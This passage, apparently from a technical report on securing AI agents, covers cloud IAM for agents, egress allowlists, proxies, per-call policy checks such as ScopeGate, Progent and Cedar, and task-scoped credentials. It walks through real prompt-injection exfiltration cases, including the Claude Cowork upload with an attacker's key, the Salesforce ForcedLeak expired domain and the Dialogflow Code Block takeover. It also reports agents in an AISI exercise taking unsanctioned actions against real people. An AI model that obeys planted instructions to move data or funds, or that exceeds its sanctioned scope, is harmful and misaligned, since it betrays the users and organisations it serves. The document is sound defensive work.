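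Many agents can run commands or short programs, and these can call the storage service directly with the agent's credentials. AWS confirms that such direct calls do not carry the mark. An attacker could include the command in the planted text. In its security advice, AWS recommends removing general tools for running commands or programs from agents that don't need them. It also recommends limiting the underlying role, because those limits apply however the call is made.

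It is less clear whether the mark carries over when a marked call triggers another call. AWS services often call each other with the original caller's permissions, an arrangement that AWS calls forward access sessions. For example, when a role reads an encrypted file, the storage service calls the key management service to decrypt it, and the key management service checks that same role. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) lists four condition keys that are set on these later calls, and neither MCP key is among them. AWS defines the MCP keys only in terms of calls that an MCP server makes. An agent might therefore use CloudFormation, a service that creates and removes groups of cloud resources, to remove a group that contains a storage bucket. The request to CloudFormation would carry the mark, but the resulting call to delete the bucket might not. A company that relies on the mark should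 test such chains or deny the call that starts them.

AWS warns that deny rules based on its former MCP permissions, such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp, no longer have any effect. An organisation that adopted an earlier version of the system and used one of these rules to keep agents out may have no block until it rewrites the rule with the new keys.

### Agent roles at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft gives agents their own type of identity in Entra ID, its identity service, and companies assign roles to each one. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends least-privilege roles because agents can take a series of actions "while no single human explicitly approves each step". It does not let companies assign agents many powerful roles because, it says, those roles "assume a human administrator with careful intent". It also blocks agents from getting certain high-risk permissions in Graph, the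 interface through which programs reach an organisation's Microsoft data.

These bans protect customers from their own worst mistakes, such as giving an agent a role for managing users, which a hijacked agent could use to delete those users. The bans don't prevent the accounts agent's misuses, which require only permission to read a finance file and make a payment.

Google also treats agents as a separate kind of principal. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that companies can grant a role to one agent, to all the agents in a project or to all those in the organisation. It suggests granting common permissions, such as writing logs, to all the agents in a project and sensitive ones, such as access to data, to individual agents. At Google's 2026 cloud conference, Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM* that allow and deny policies for agents were generally available.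 A ceiling similar to a permission boundary was in preview, and a policy type that could require a person's approval for sensitive actions was still to come.

Google's rules for MCP differ usefully from Amazon's mark. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, an agent needs one permission to call MCP tools and another for the data behind the tool, and the call fails if either is missing. A policy can test the tool's name, the service it belongs to and whether it only reads data, so a company can block every tool that makes changes and still allow read-only tools. If such a rule covered the accounts agent's tools, it would block the diverted payment along with all the agent's other payments, but it would still allow the payroll read, which changes nothing.

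### When a permission reaches further than its name

AWS advises customers to judge a permission by the damage it could cause, but they can do this only if they know what the permission can affect. Sometimes even the cloud provider is mistaken about this. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Microsoft had fixed the Agent ID Administrator role, which was meant for managing agents' identities. Before the fix, people with the role could also take over other programs' identities, including some with much greater powers.

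Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer support chatbots. Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot's instructions, and the permission to do so, dialogflow.playbooks.update, can be limited to one chatbot. But *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, shows that anyone with this permission on one chatbot could take control of all the chatbots in the same project that used Code Blocks.

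Google ran the Code Blocks from all those chatbots in one shared environment. Varonis researchers found that a Code Block could overwrite the file that executed every other Code Block there. They replaced that file with a version that copied conversations to an outside server and could insert messages into them, such as a false request for the customer to log in again. They then restored the original Code Block, so the developer's console looked normal. Google's logs did not record the overwritten file.

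The policy engine had no basis for blocking any of this, because the researchers held the edit permission for one chatbot and edited that chatbot. The damage spread through an environment that the policy did not describe. The Hacker News points out that the attack did not involve fooling a model. But if a company had given the same permission to an agent that maintained its chatbots, an attacker who hijacked that agent could have done the same thing.

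Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. In *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (Axios, 2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything. Varonis also knew of no attacks before the repair, but it recommends that customers review past chatbot edits for anything suspicious.

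The researchers found a related weakness in the network controls. Some companies had put their chatbots inside a perimeter meant to stop data from leaving. The shared environment was outside that perimeter and had open internet access, so a Code Block could send data to any server.

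## Network egress allowlists: why a permitted destination can still receive stolen data

Companies usually use a network allowlist, also called an egress allowlist, to block the kind of open internet access that Varonis found. The accounts agent has one. If planted text tells the agent to send the payroll file to an attacker's server, the connection fails because that server isn't on the list. But the storage service is on the list, and the attacker can open an account there.

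### How an outbound proxy decides

Companies often enforce the list with a proxy, a program that makes network connections for other programs. Suppose the accounts agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts the files and networks its code can reach. An upload then goes like this:

1. The agent asks the proxy to connect it to a host name, the part of a web address that identifies a server or service.
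2. The proxy compares the name with the entries on the list. An entry can be one exact name or a pattern such as `*.amazonaws.com`, which matches every name with that ending.
3. If nothing matches, the proxy drops the connection.
4. If an entry matches, the proxy opens the connection and relays whatever the two sides send.

Code can ignore a setting that tells it to use a proxy, so the sandbox must have no other route to the internet. Engineers therefore put the sandbox on an internal network and make the proxy the only program connected to both that network and the internet.

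The agent and the storage service encrypt their messages, so the proxy normally relays them without being able to read them. Here is a routine upload beside the payroll upload:

| | Routine upload | Payroll upload | Can the proxy read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | The storage service | The storage service | Yes |
| Receiving account | The company's | The attacker's | No |
| Credential | The company's | The attacker's | No |
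| Contents | A list of paid invoices | Every employee's salary | No |

The host name is the same in both cases, so the proxy passes both.

A more precise list sometimes helps. On AWS, a storage container can have its own host name, so a company could permit only the names of its own containers. Developers often permit `*.amazonaws.com` instead. The security company PromptArmor warns against this in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), because any AWS customer, including an attacker, can register a name that matches. Many other services use one host name for all customers, so even an exact entry cannot separate the company's account from the attacker's.

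### The Claude Cowork upload

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an office-work agent that uses the Claude model to work on files in a folder the user chooses. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and blocked the machine's connections to most of the internet. It had to permit connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

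Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that exception. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files, added a document from the internet that contained hidden instructions, and asked Cowork to analyse the files. The hidden instructions led Claude to upload one of the files to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's API key. An API key identifies the customer making a request, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account. It contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this.

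PromptArmor ran this demonstration with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way, though it was better at resisting planted instructions.

Short-lived tokens and proofs of possession don't address this attack, because they protect the company's credential and the agent used the attacker's.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported the same weakness in October 2025, before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of the sandbox where Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code. The first entry on the default allowlist was Anthropic's own service, even though the setting was called "Package managers only", which suggests that code could do little except download software. Text planted by Rehberger led Claude to save the user's last conversation to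 a file and upload it to Rehberger's account on that service, which accepted files of up to 30 megabytes. Claude refused many versions of the text, often because the key in it looked suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found one that worked.

Anthropic closed the report within an hour, classing it as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Rehberger objected that the fault was in the default network settings, adding, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, five days after the report, Anthropic agreed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the case. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had still not fixed the flaw when Cowork came out.

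Anthropic first responded to the Cowork report by stressing that users should watch what the agent did and by promising changes to the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the fix it had made by May. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because a check on the virtual machine's own connections would miss that traffic.

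Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, and the attacker's key was valid. The company's account describes the fix to Cowork but does not mention a matching change to the chat product that Rehberger tested.

Anthropic writes of the original failure that the "sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function a program can reach at that address. When the accounts agent's company allows access to the storage service so that the agent can read invoices, it also allows uploads to any other customer's account there.

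### An expired domain at Salesforce

A permitted domain can also pass to a new owner. In 2025, the security company Noma Labs found such a domain on an allowlist belonging to Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep customer records. Noma's report, *ForcedLeak* (reposted on a forum by Nytro, 2025), concerns Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents.

The planted text arrived through a company's web form for sales enquiries, which had a description field that accepted up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to answer the enquiry, the agent also followed the planted instructions. It collected the email addresses of other potential customers and put them into the URL of an image in its reply. To display the image, the employee's browser would request that URL, sending the email addresses to whoever ran the server.

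Salesforce defended against this by giving the browser a list of domains from which its pages could load images. The browser, rather than a proxy, enforced this list. One domain on it, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, so Noma bought it for $5 and received the data there.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted domains. The restriction took effect on 8 September, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, and customers had to register any outside domains their agents needed. Willison adds that Salesforce audited and corrected the browser's list.

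In the Cowork case, Anthropic owned the permitted domain throughout, and the data escaped because many customers share that domain. In the Salesforce case, the permitted domain had a new owner. Companies can largely prevent this second problem by renewing the domains they own, removing unused domains from the allowlist and periodically checking who owns the rest. Encryption does not reveal a change of owner, because the new owner can obtain a valid certificate for the domain. These ownership checks do not help with a shared host, because it still belongs to the company expected to own it.

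Salesforce's list also had the other weakness. It included `*.amazonaws.com`, so an attacker with an AWS account might have been able to receive the data there without spending the $5.

Shared hosts are hard to avoid because they include many useful sites. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the current instructions for another of its agents, uses Google Docs as the example of a site to trust. PromptArmor points out that Google Forms uses the same host name, so a hijacked agent could submit data to an attacker's form. Coding agents often need GitHub, where developers share code, and npm, which distributes software packages. Anyone can publish on either site, so a hijacked agent can publish a company's data there for the attacker to collect. An attacker can also use a GitHub page to send the agent further instructions.

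PromptArmor suggests asking, before permitting a domain, whether an attacker could get the agent to write data there by supplying a key or a location. This is possible on most large services, so a company that needs them has to control more than the host name.

### Restricting traffic to the company's own account

Some services let a customer declare which accounts its network may use, a feature often called tenant restrictions. In Anthropic's version, the customer's proxy adds a header (a labelled line at the start of a web request) that lists the organisations the customer has approved. Anthropic checks the header and refuses any request for an account outside those organisations, whether it uses an API key or an ordinary login. This setup would have blocked the Cowork upload, because the attacker's key belonged to an unlisted organisation.

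The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header. Anthropic also tells customers to set the header on every request, replacing any existing one. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to include a header naming the attacker's organisation, and the proxy would leave it in place. Anthropic's version for government agencies works similarly, and Anthropic warns that the restriction applies only to traffic that passes through the proxy, so any other route to the internet is unprotected.

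Each service has to support the feature. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a Microsoft setup guide, lists ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub among those that do. Cloud providers have an equivalent for storage. On AWS, a company can send its traffic through a private connection, called an endpoint, and attach a policy that allows requests only to storage in the company's own accounts. This would stop the payroll upload as the attacker planned it. It would also stop the agent from fetching an invoice from a supplier's storage, unless an engineer added an exception for the supplier's account. That exception would need to allow reading but not writing.

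### Letting the proxy supply the credential

The company can instead keep every credential outside the sandbox and have the proxy add the right one to each request. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, does this for coding agents. The agent has only a placeholder, and when it calls a service, a proxy on the user's computer overwrites the corresponding header with the real credential before sending the request on. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement to companies that want stricter protection for its coding agent, and uses one itself for an agent that works in the messaging service Slack.

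People usually adopt this design so that a hijacked agent cannot leak a key, but it can also keep uploads out of an attacker's account. Suppose the planted text gives the accounts agent a key to the attacker's storage account. The proxy replaces that key with the company's, which cannot write to the attacker's account, so the storage service refuses the upload. At a service like Anthropic's, where the key alone determines the account, the file would go to the company's own account.

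This works only if the proxy removes whatever credential the agent supplies. NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, does so for calls to language models. A proxy that adds a key only when one is missing would let the attacker's key through. The proxy also has to check every place where a service accepts credentials. Some storage services accept a signed web address that itself grants permission to upload, so the attacker could put one in the planted text instead of a key. The proxy would have to reject such addresses or remove the signature.

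When a proxy adds the company's key to each request, a hijacked agent never sees the key but can still make any call it allows. The agent could email the payroll file to the attacker from the company's mailbox, and the request would pass because it uses an allowed service, the company's account and the correct credential. On some storage services, it could create a public link to the file without moving it out of the company's account. Tenant restrictions have the same gap because they only control which account the agent uses, and many services can share data from that account with anyone.

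### Inspecting what leaves

A proxy that decrypts traffic can also search it for sensitive material, such as bank account numbers or a column of salaries. The search catches careless leaks but is weaker against an attacker who can make the agent run code, because the agent can encrypt or scramble the file before sending it. If the proxy blocks everything it can't read, it also blocks the compressed and encrypted files that businesses send every day.

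Searching the contents of an upload also can't identify a theft when the agent has a proper reason to send the same data. If the accounts agent saves a copy of the payroll file to the company's own storage each month, that upload has the same contents as the theft, and only the receiving account differs. Some designs track how sensitive the data is as it moves through the agent, or block uploads after the agent has read the payroll file, but both need information that an ordinary proxy doesn't have.

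OpenAI checks the web address instead of the contents. An agent can leak data just by opening a link, as the Salesforce case shows, because the address itself can carry the data. gend.co's *AI agent link safety* explains that OpenAI's agents automatically open an address only if a separate index of the public web already contains it. An address with Dana's salary in it would not be in the index, because the agent has just composed it. The user then gets a warning and can choose whether to continue. This test works well for links because nobody has to define what counts as sensitive. It does not help with the payroll upload, where the address can be ordinary and the stolen data is in the body of the request.

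Inspecting traffic has its own risks. A proxy that decrypts everything handles the company's credentials and payroll data in readable form, so an attacker who breaks into the proxy gets both. The proxy's code may also contain mistakes. Anthropic found that the standard software it used for isolation had been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed in Cowork.

### Closing the network, and what a list is worth

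An agent with no network access cannot upload anything, and many jobs that involve only local files can be done this way. The sandbox for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, denies network access by default, and Embrace The Red notes that claude.ai users can turn off network access for code. But an agent without network access can't download a software package or look up a supplier, and the accounts agent could not do its job without email and payments.

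The company could run the code that the agent writes in a sandbox with no network access, and use a few fixed tools outside the sandbox to read invoices, send emails and make payments. An upload program written by the agent could not reach the network, so the payroll upload would fail unless one of the tools allowed uploads to any account. The email tool could still send the payroll file to a stranger, because the sandbox's network rules do not apply to tools that run outside it. Cowork has a similar limit, since tools installed on users' own computers run outside its virtual machine.

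An allowlist is still one of the better defences against a hijacked agent, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came from the employee, so Claude had no third-party text to treat as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this: a network rule that blocked the address, or a file rule that kept the credentials out of reach.

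Rehberger, whose report exposed the gap in Anthropic's list, also favours network controls. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that, after taking over Claude Code through a web page in August 2026, Rehberger argued that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing traffic. A short allowlist leaves an attacker far fewer places to send data. The attacker must find a permitted service that will pass the data on, and often needs an account there, which the provider can suspend and may be able to trace.

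For the accounts agent, these benefits apply only to data that leaves the company. The payroll read uses finance storage, which the agent must be able to reach. The diverted and inflated payments both go through the payment service, from the company's own bank account and with its own credential, so the proxy passes them like any other supplier payment.

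## Rules that check each call and its values

When the accounts agent pays an attacker instead of Northwind, the call it sends to the payment service contains the attacker's account number. Identity checks, roles and network allowlists don't check that number. A company can add an enforcement point that reads it and refuses the call before any money moves. The enforcement point is fairly easy to build, but it is hard to write rules for it that an attacker can't influence and that still allow legitimate work.

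### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Developers usually build agents with a framework, software that connects a language model to its tools. The framework gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes, such as an account number and an amount for a payment. To make a payment, the model writes a call with those values filled in, and the framework runs it.

Developers can choose which tools go on the list, and they can also have a program decide whether each call the model writes may run with the values it contains. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the first "capability gating" (unrelated to Hardy's unforgeable tickets) and the second "per-call authorization", and argues that common frameworks treat one as if it were the other. Frameworks often check the form of a call as well, and may reject a list where the tool expects text,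 but this check would not catch an attacker's account number, because it has the same form as Northwind's.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. None of the three had a default check that examines the values in each call before the call takes effect and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

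LangChain finds the tool the model names, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these can't block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action an agent can take and the permissions of its API key. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

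To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system. The same call failed with a per-call check.

Mellafe Zuvic does not present this as a software flaw. The frameworks leave developers to decide whether to allow a call, and developers can add their own check or require a person's approval. The danger is that a developer will assume the framework has already checked the call. The audit also did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more than the public code does. Surapani and colleagues also want a decision on every call, including low-risk reads as well as payments, instead of broad trust granted in advance.

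### ScopeGate, stage by stage

ScopeGate, the check used in that demonstration, is Mellafe Zuvic's own design. It is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It takes the proposed call, some trusted facts about the session and a policy written by the company's staff, and it either allows or denies the call. The policy for the accounts agent's payment tool might contain these settings:

| Setting | Value |
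|---|---|
| Tool | Make a payment |
| Permitted accounts | Those in the supplier register |
| Ceiling | £10,000 |
| Protection against repeats | Required |

ScopeGate then checks each call in this order:

1. Known tool. ScopeGate denies the call if the policy doesn't list the tool. A misspelt name fails here, as does a tool that the agent has discovered for itself.
2. Permitted values. Staff can attach a list of permitted values to any argument. ScopeGate denies the call if a value is missing from its list.
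3. Money ceiling. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Protection against repeats. Some calls need an idempotency key, a label for one intended action that lets a payment service recognise a second attempt at the same payment. The key has to come from the trusted session facts, and ScopeGate denies the call if there isn't one.
5. Refusal by default. ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check. If the checking itself produces an error, it denies the call.

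An early version of ScopeGate had a flaw in its money check, which denied a payment only if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers use a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether NaN is greater or smaller than a number comes out false. A payment of NaN therefore passed the check, because it was not "greater than £10,000". The current version allows a payment only if it can confirm that the amount is within the range, so it rejects NaN.

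The algorithm has three gaps. It ignores any argument that has no list and isn't a money amount. It also checks each argument separately, so the agent could send Northwind's £4,200 to a different registered supplier. And it checks only that an idempotency key is present, so the payment service has to detect reused keys.

### The four misuses

Suppose the company puts ScopeGate in front of all the accounts agent's tools.

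| Misuse | The value that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll read | The payroll file, which the agent needs at month end | Allowed |
| Diverted payment | An account number missing from the supplier register | Refused |
| Payroll upload | The storage account that receives the file | Refused only if staff have fixed the upload destinations |
| Inflated payment | £9,400, which is under the ceiling | Allowed |

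ScopeGate stops the diverted payment because the attacker can write the invoice but not the register.

A rule can stop the payroll upload only if the upload tool takes the destination as an argument and staff list the company's own accounts as the only permitted values. The agent must also have no other way to upload. If it has a general tool for running code, the argument is a whole program, and staff can't list every acceptable program.

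The payroll read passes because the theft and the month-end job use the same tool and file name. The inflated payment passes because Northwind is a real supplier and £9,400 is an acceptable amount. Staff could set a ceiling of £5,000 for Northwind, but then ScopeGate would also refuse a genuine bill for £9,400. A better rule would compare the amount with a purchase order that the supplier can't alter, if the company keeps such records. A ceiling also applies to each payment separately, so ten payments of £9,000 would pass under the current rule unless something else kept a running total.

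### The cause of a call makes no difference

ScopeGate compares the values in a call with the policy, regardless of why the model made the call. If the agent misreads a digit in Northwind's account number, ScopeGate refuses the payment just as it would refuse one to an attacker. The same check applies if someone has tampered with the model during training so that a trigger phrase sets off a harmful action. Mellafe Zuvic considers this useful because researchers still have no reliable way to find such triggers. But ScopeGate allows a harmful call if it has the same values as a legitimate one.

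A model can also choose a harmful action without being attacked or making a simple mistake. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 trials of a hacking exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took these actions to complete the exercise, and in the worst case one tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. AISI announced tighter network controls, monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and changes to its test design, including checks that each task can be solved as intended.

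### What ScopeGate's tests support

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed attacks on ScopeGate, which allowed none of them. Some disguised a forbidden value with extra spaces, invisible characters or look-alike letters, and others used odd amounts or left out the idempotency key. A language model then made 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and was told the reason for each refusal. Of these attempts, 29 were unauthorised calls, which ScopeGate denied, nine were malformed, and two were harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of ten honest calls.

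In another test, similar to the diverted payment, two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, ran a simulated payment assistant and received a false message that looked like a routine update from the finance department. Both models tried to pay the attacker in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every payment. Mellafe Zuvic also tested 27 models with planted text that presented a forbidden call as part of the user's task. On average, cheaper models attempted the call in 60% of trials and flagship models in 19%.

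These results are good evidence that spelling tricks won't get a forbidden value past an exact comparison with a fixed list. They are weaker evidence of how the check would perform in a working business, because the payments were simulated, one person designed the tests, and the 40 attempts came from one attacking model.

The ten honest calls establish very little about how often ScopeGate wrongly refuses honest calls. If it refused about 26% of them, ten in a row would still pass about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the ten calls were typical of a company's work. A company that often pays new suppliers would see more refusals, because ScopeGate refuses every payment to an account that isn't yet in the register.

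### Progent's changing rules

A fixed list of settings suits an agent with a few predictable jobs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents whose tasks vary. A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as an amount below a limit or an address that matches a pattern. The rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or sends the model an explanation so that it can try something else. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

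A language model writes the rules for each task, at first from only the user's request and the list of tools. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

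Progent treats these two proposals differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that a proposed policy P′ would allow. Progent applies the new policy automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Limiting posts to one Slack name passes the test, but adding the right to post does not, so it needs approval. If a planted instruction later told the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the policy would need another new permission, and the approver could refuse it. Only 6% of updates in one set of tests needed approval.

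Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another collection, ASB. In these tests, Progent accepted every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task needs, and the inflated payment is such an attack.

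Later tests by other researchers support the security result but show a major drawback. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent did no better, at 2.6%. They used one small model and one attack template, so a stronger attack might still work.

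Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, gave agents 60 tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. The results with and without Progent were:

| Model | Honest tasks completed, without → with Progent | Successful attacks, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.33% → 6.67% | 37.80% → 1.69% |
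| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.67% → 25.00% | 20.61% → 1.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.00% → 13.33% | 11.89% → 0.00% |

Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when an agent had many tools. The errors built up over a long task until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. The low attack rates are therefore less impressive, because blocking that many tools also limits what an attacker can do with the agent.

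### Cedar rules at Amazon

Amazon sells a check of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each call with rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. AWS released the feature for general use on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A rule for the accounts agent might look like this, with invented account numbers:

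```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MakePayment",
  resource
)
when {
  ["NW-20417", "HB-88120"].contains(context.input.account) &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 10000
};
```

The rule allows a payment of up to £10,000 to either of two listed accounts. As with Amazon's ordinary role policies, the gateway refuses everything else by default, and a forbid rule overrides a permit rule. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

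AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes between two sources of the facts a rule checks. Some facts come from the user's signed token, which the model can't change. Others, such as an account number, come from the call the model wrote, so a rule should limit them to acceptable values.

Cedar leaves out loops and other features that would make rules hard to analyse. AWS can therefore turn a set of rules into a mathematical formula and look for mistakes, such as a rule that allows everything or two rules that cancel each other out. It can also compare a policy before and after an edit. In one AWS example, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an edit then limits that refusal to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis shows that the policy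 has become more permissive even though the edit added a condition.

The analysis can't detect a wrong fact, such as an attacker's account number in the list, because the rule is still logical. AWS also notes that standard Cedar rules check only the current request. Rules in AWS's newer language, Dogwood, can also check earlier calls, but those that do lose Cedar's formal analysis, as InfoQ (2026) reports.

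### Who writes the rules

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of ScopeGate's policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if staff prepare the policy long before the agent runs. Otherwise the text that changes the account number in a call could also change it in the rule. The same applies to the supplier register. If the accounts agent updates the register from suppliers' emails, an attacker can email new bank details and then send an invoice.

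Progent relaxes this condition by letting a model write the rules and using a solver to check the changes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's results may lead the model to loosen the rules during an update. The solver would detect the loosening, but someone would still have to reject it.

Dana asks the agent to pay Northwind's invoice but doesn't give the account number, so the initial policy can't contain it. If that policy allows payments to any account, the model may read the invoice and propose limiting payments to the account printed there, which is the attacker's. This change only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. The policy then allows the diverted payment and forbids the correct one. If the initial policy allows no payments at all, adding the attacker's account needs approval,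 but the approver has to know that the number is wrong. In either case, the company needs the supplier register or a similar record to check the account number. Shi and colleagues' careful reviewer avoided the first mistake by never allowing payments without a limit on the recipient.

Fixed rules avoid this corruption but block legitimate work that their writers didn't foresee. When Northwind really does change banks, ScopeGate blocks the payment until finance staff update the register. They might first confirm the new account by phoning Northwind on a number they already have. This delays the payment, and the attacker may try to deceive the staff instead, but a planted email can no longer redirect the money by itself.

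A company can save labour by having a model draft rules from documents that outsiders can't alter. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) convert an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and written company policies into Cedar rules, using one step to generate the rules and another to critique them. On a set of medical tasks, these rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules.

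Drafts like these can contain serious mistakes even when no attacker is involved. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gives the example of a policy that lets "the assigned nurse" see a record, which a model may turn into a rule that admits any nurse. When a model wrote the rules directly, it left out the necessary condition in 60% of the rules that should have depended on ownership and 44% of those that should have depended on a record's status. Fixed checks on the drafts removed these failures from the test set. *ActGov* (2026) also treats the model's rules as proposals, and puts a set into use only after a solver finds no violation of security conditions defined in advance. Somebody still has to choose those conditions, and the solver can't detect violations of any that were left out.

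Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 14 of 21 agent products let users specify policies. Often the policy is a file of plain-language instructions that the agent itself is supposed to follow, which gives little protection once someone has hijacked the agent. Some products also enforce rules outside the model. Claude Code, for example, has rules that allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first.

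Users may make little use of such rules to settle decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

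The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

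## Credentials limited to one task

The accounts agent can open the payroll file on any day of the month because it holds that permission for as long as it has its role. A company can instead issue permissions for each task. When Dana asks the agent to pay Northwind, the agent receives a credential that covers only that payment and soon expires. For the month-end payroll run, it receives a different credential that covers the payroll file. The storage service can then distinguish the theft from the legitimate read because the Northwind credential does not cover the payroll file, even though the caller, action, file and service are the same in both cases.

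Task-limited credentials work only if the agent doesn't also hold its old, broad credential, since a hijacked agent would use that one. Suppose the company gives the broad credentials to a small trusted program, the task service, which reads no email and contains no language model. The service issues a narrow credential when each task starts and keeps the tasks in separate sessions, so that an agent paying Northwind can't get the payroll credential.

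### How a macaroon gets narrower

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. Engineers call this attenuation. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

Here is how the agent would get a macaroon for reading invoices:

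1. The storage service makes up an identifier and computes a first signature with a secret key K that only it holds: sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
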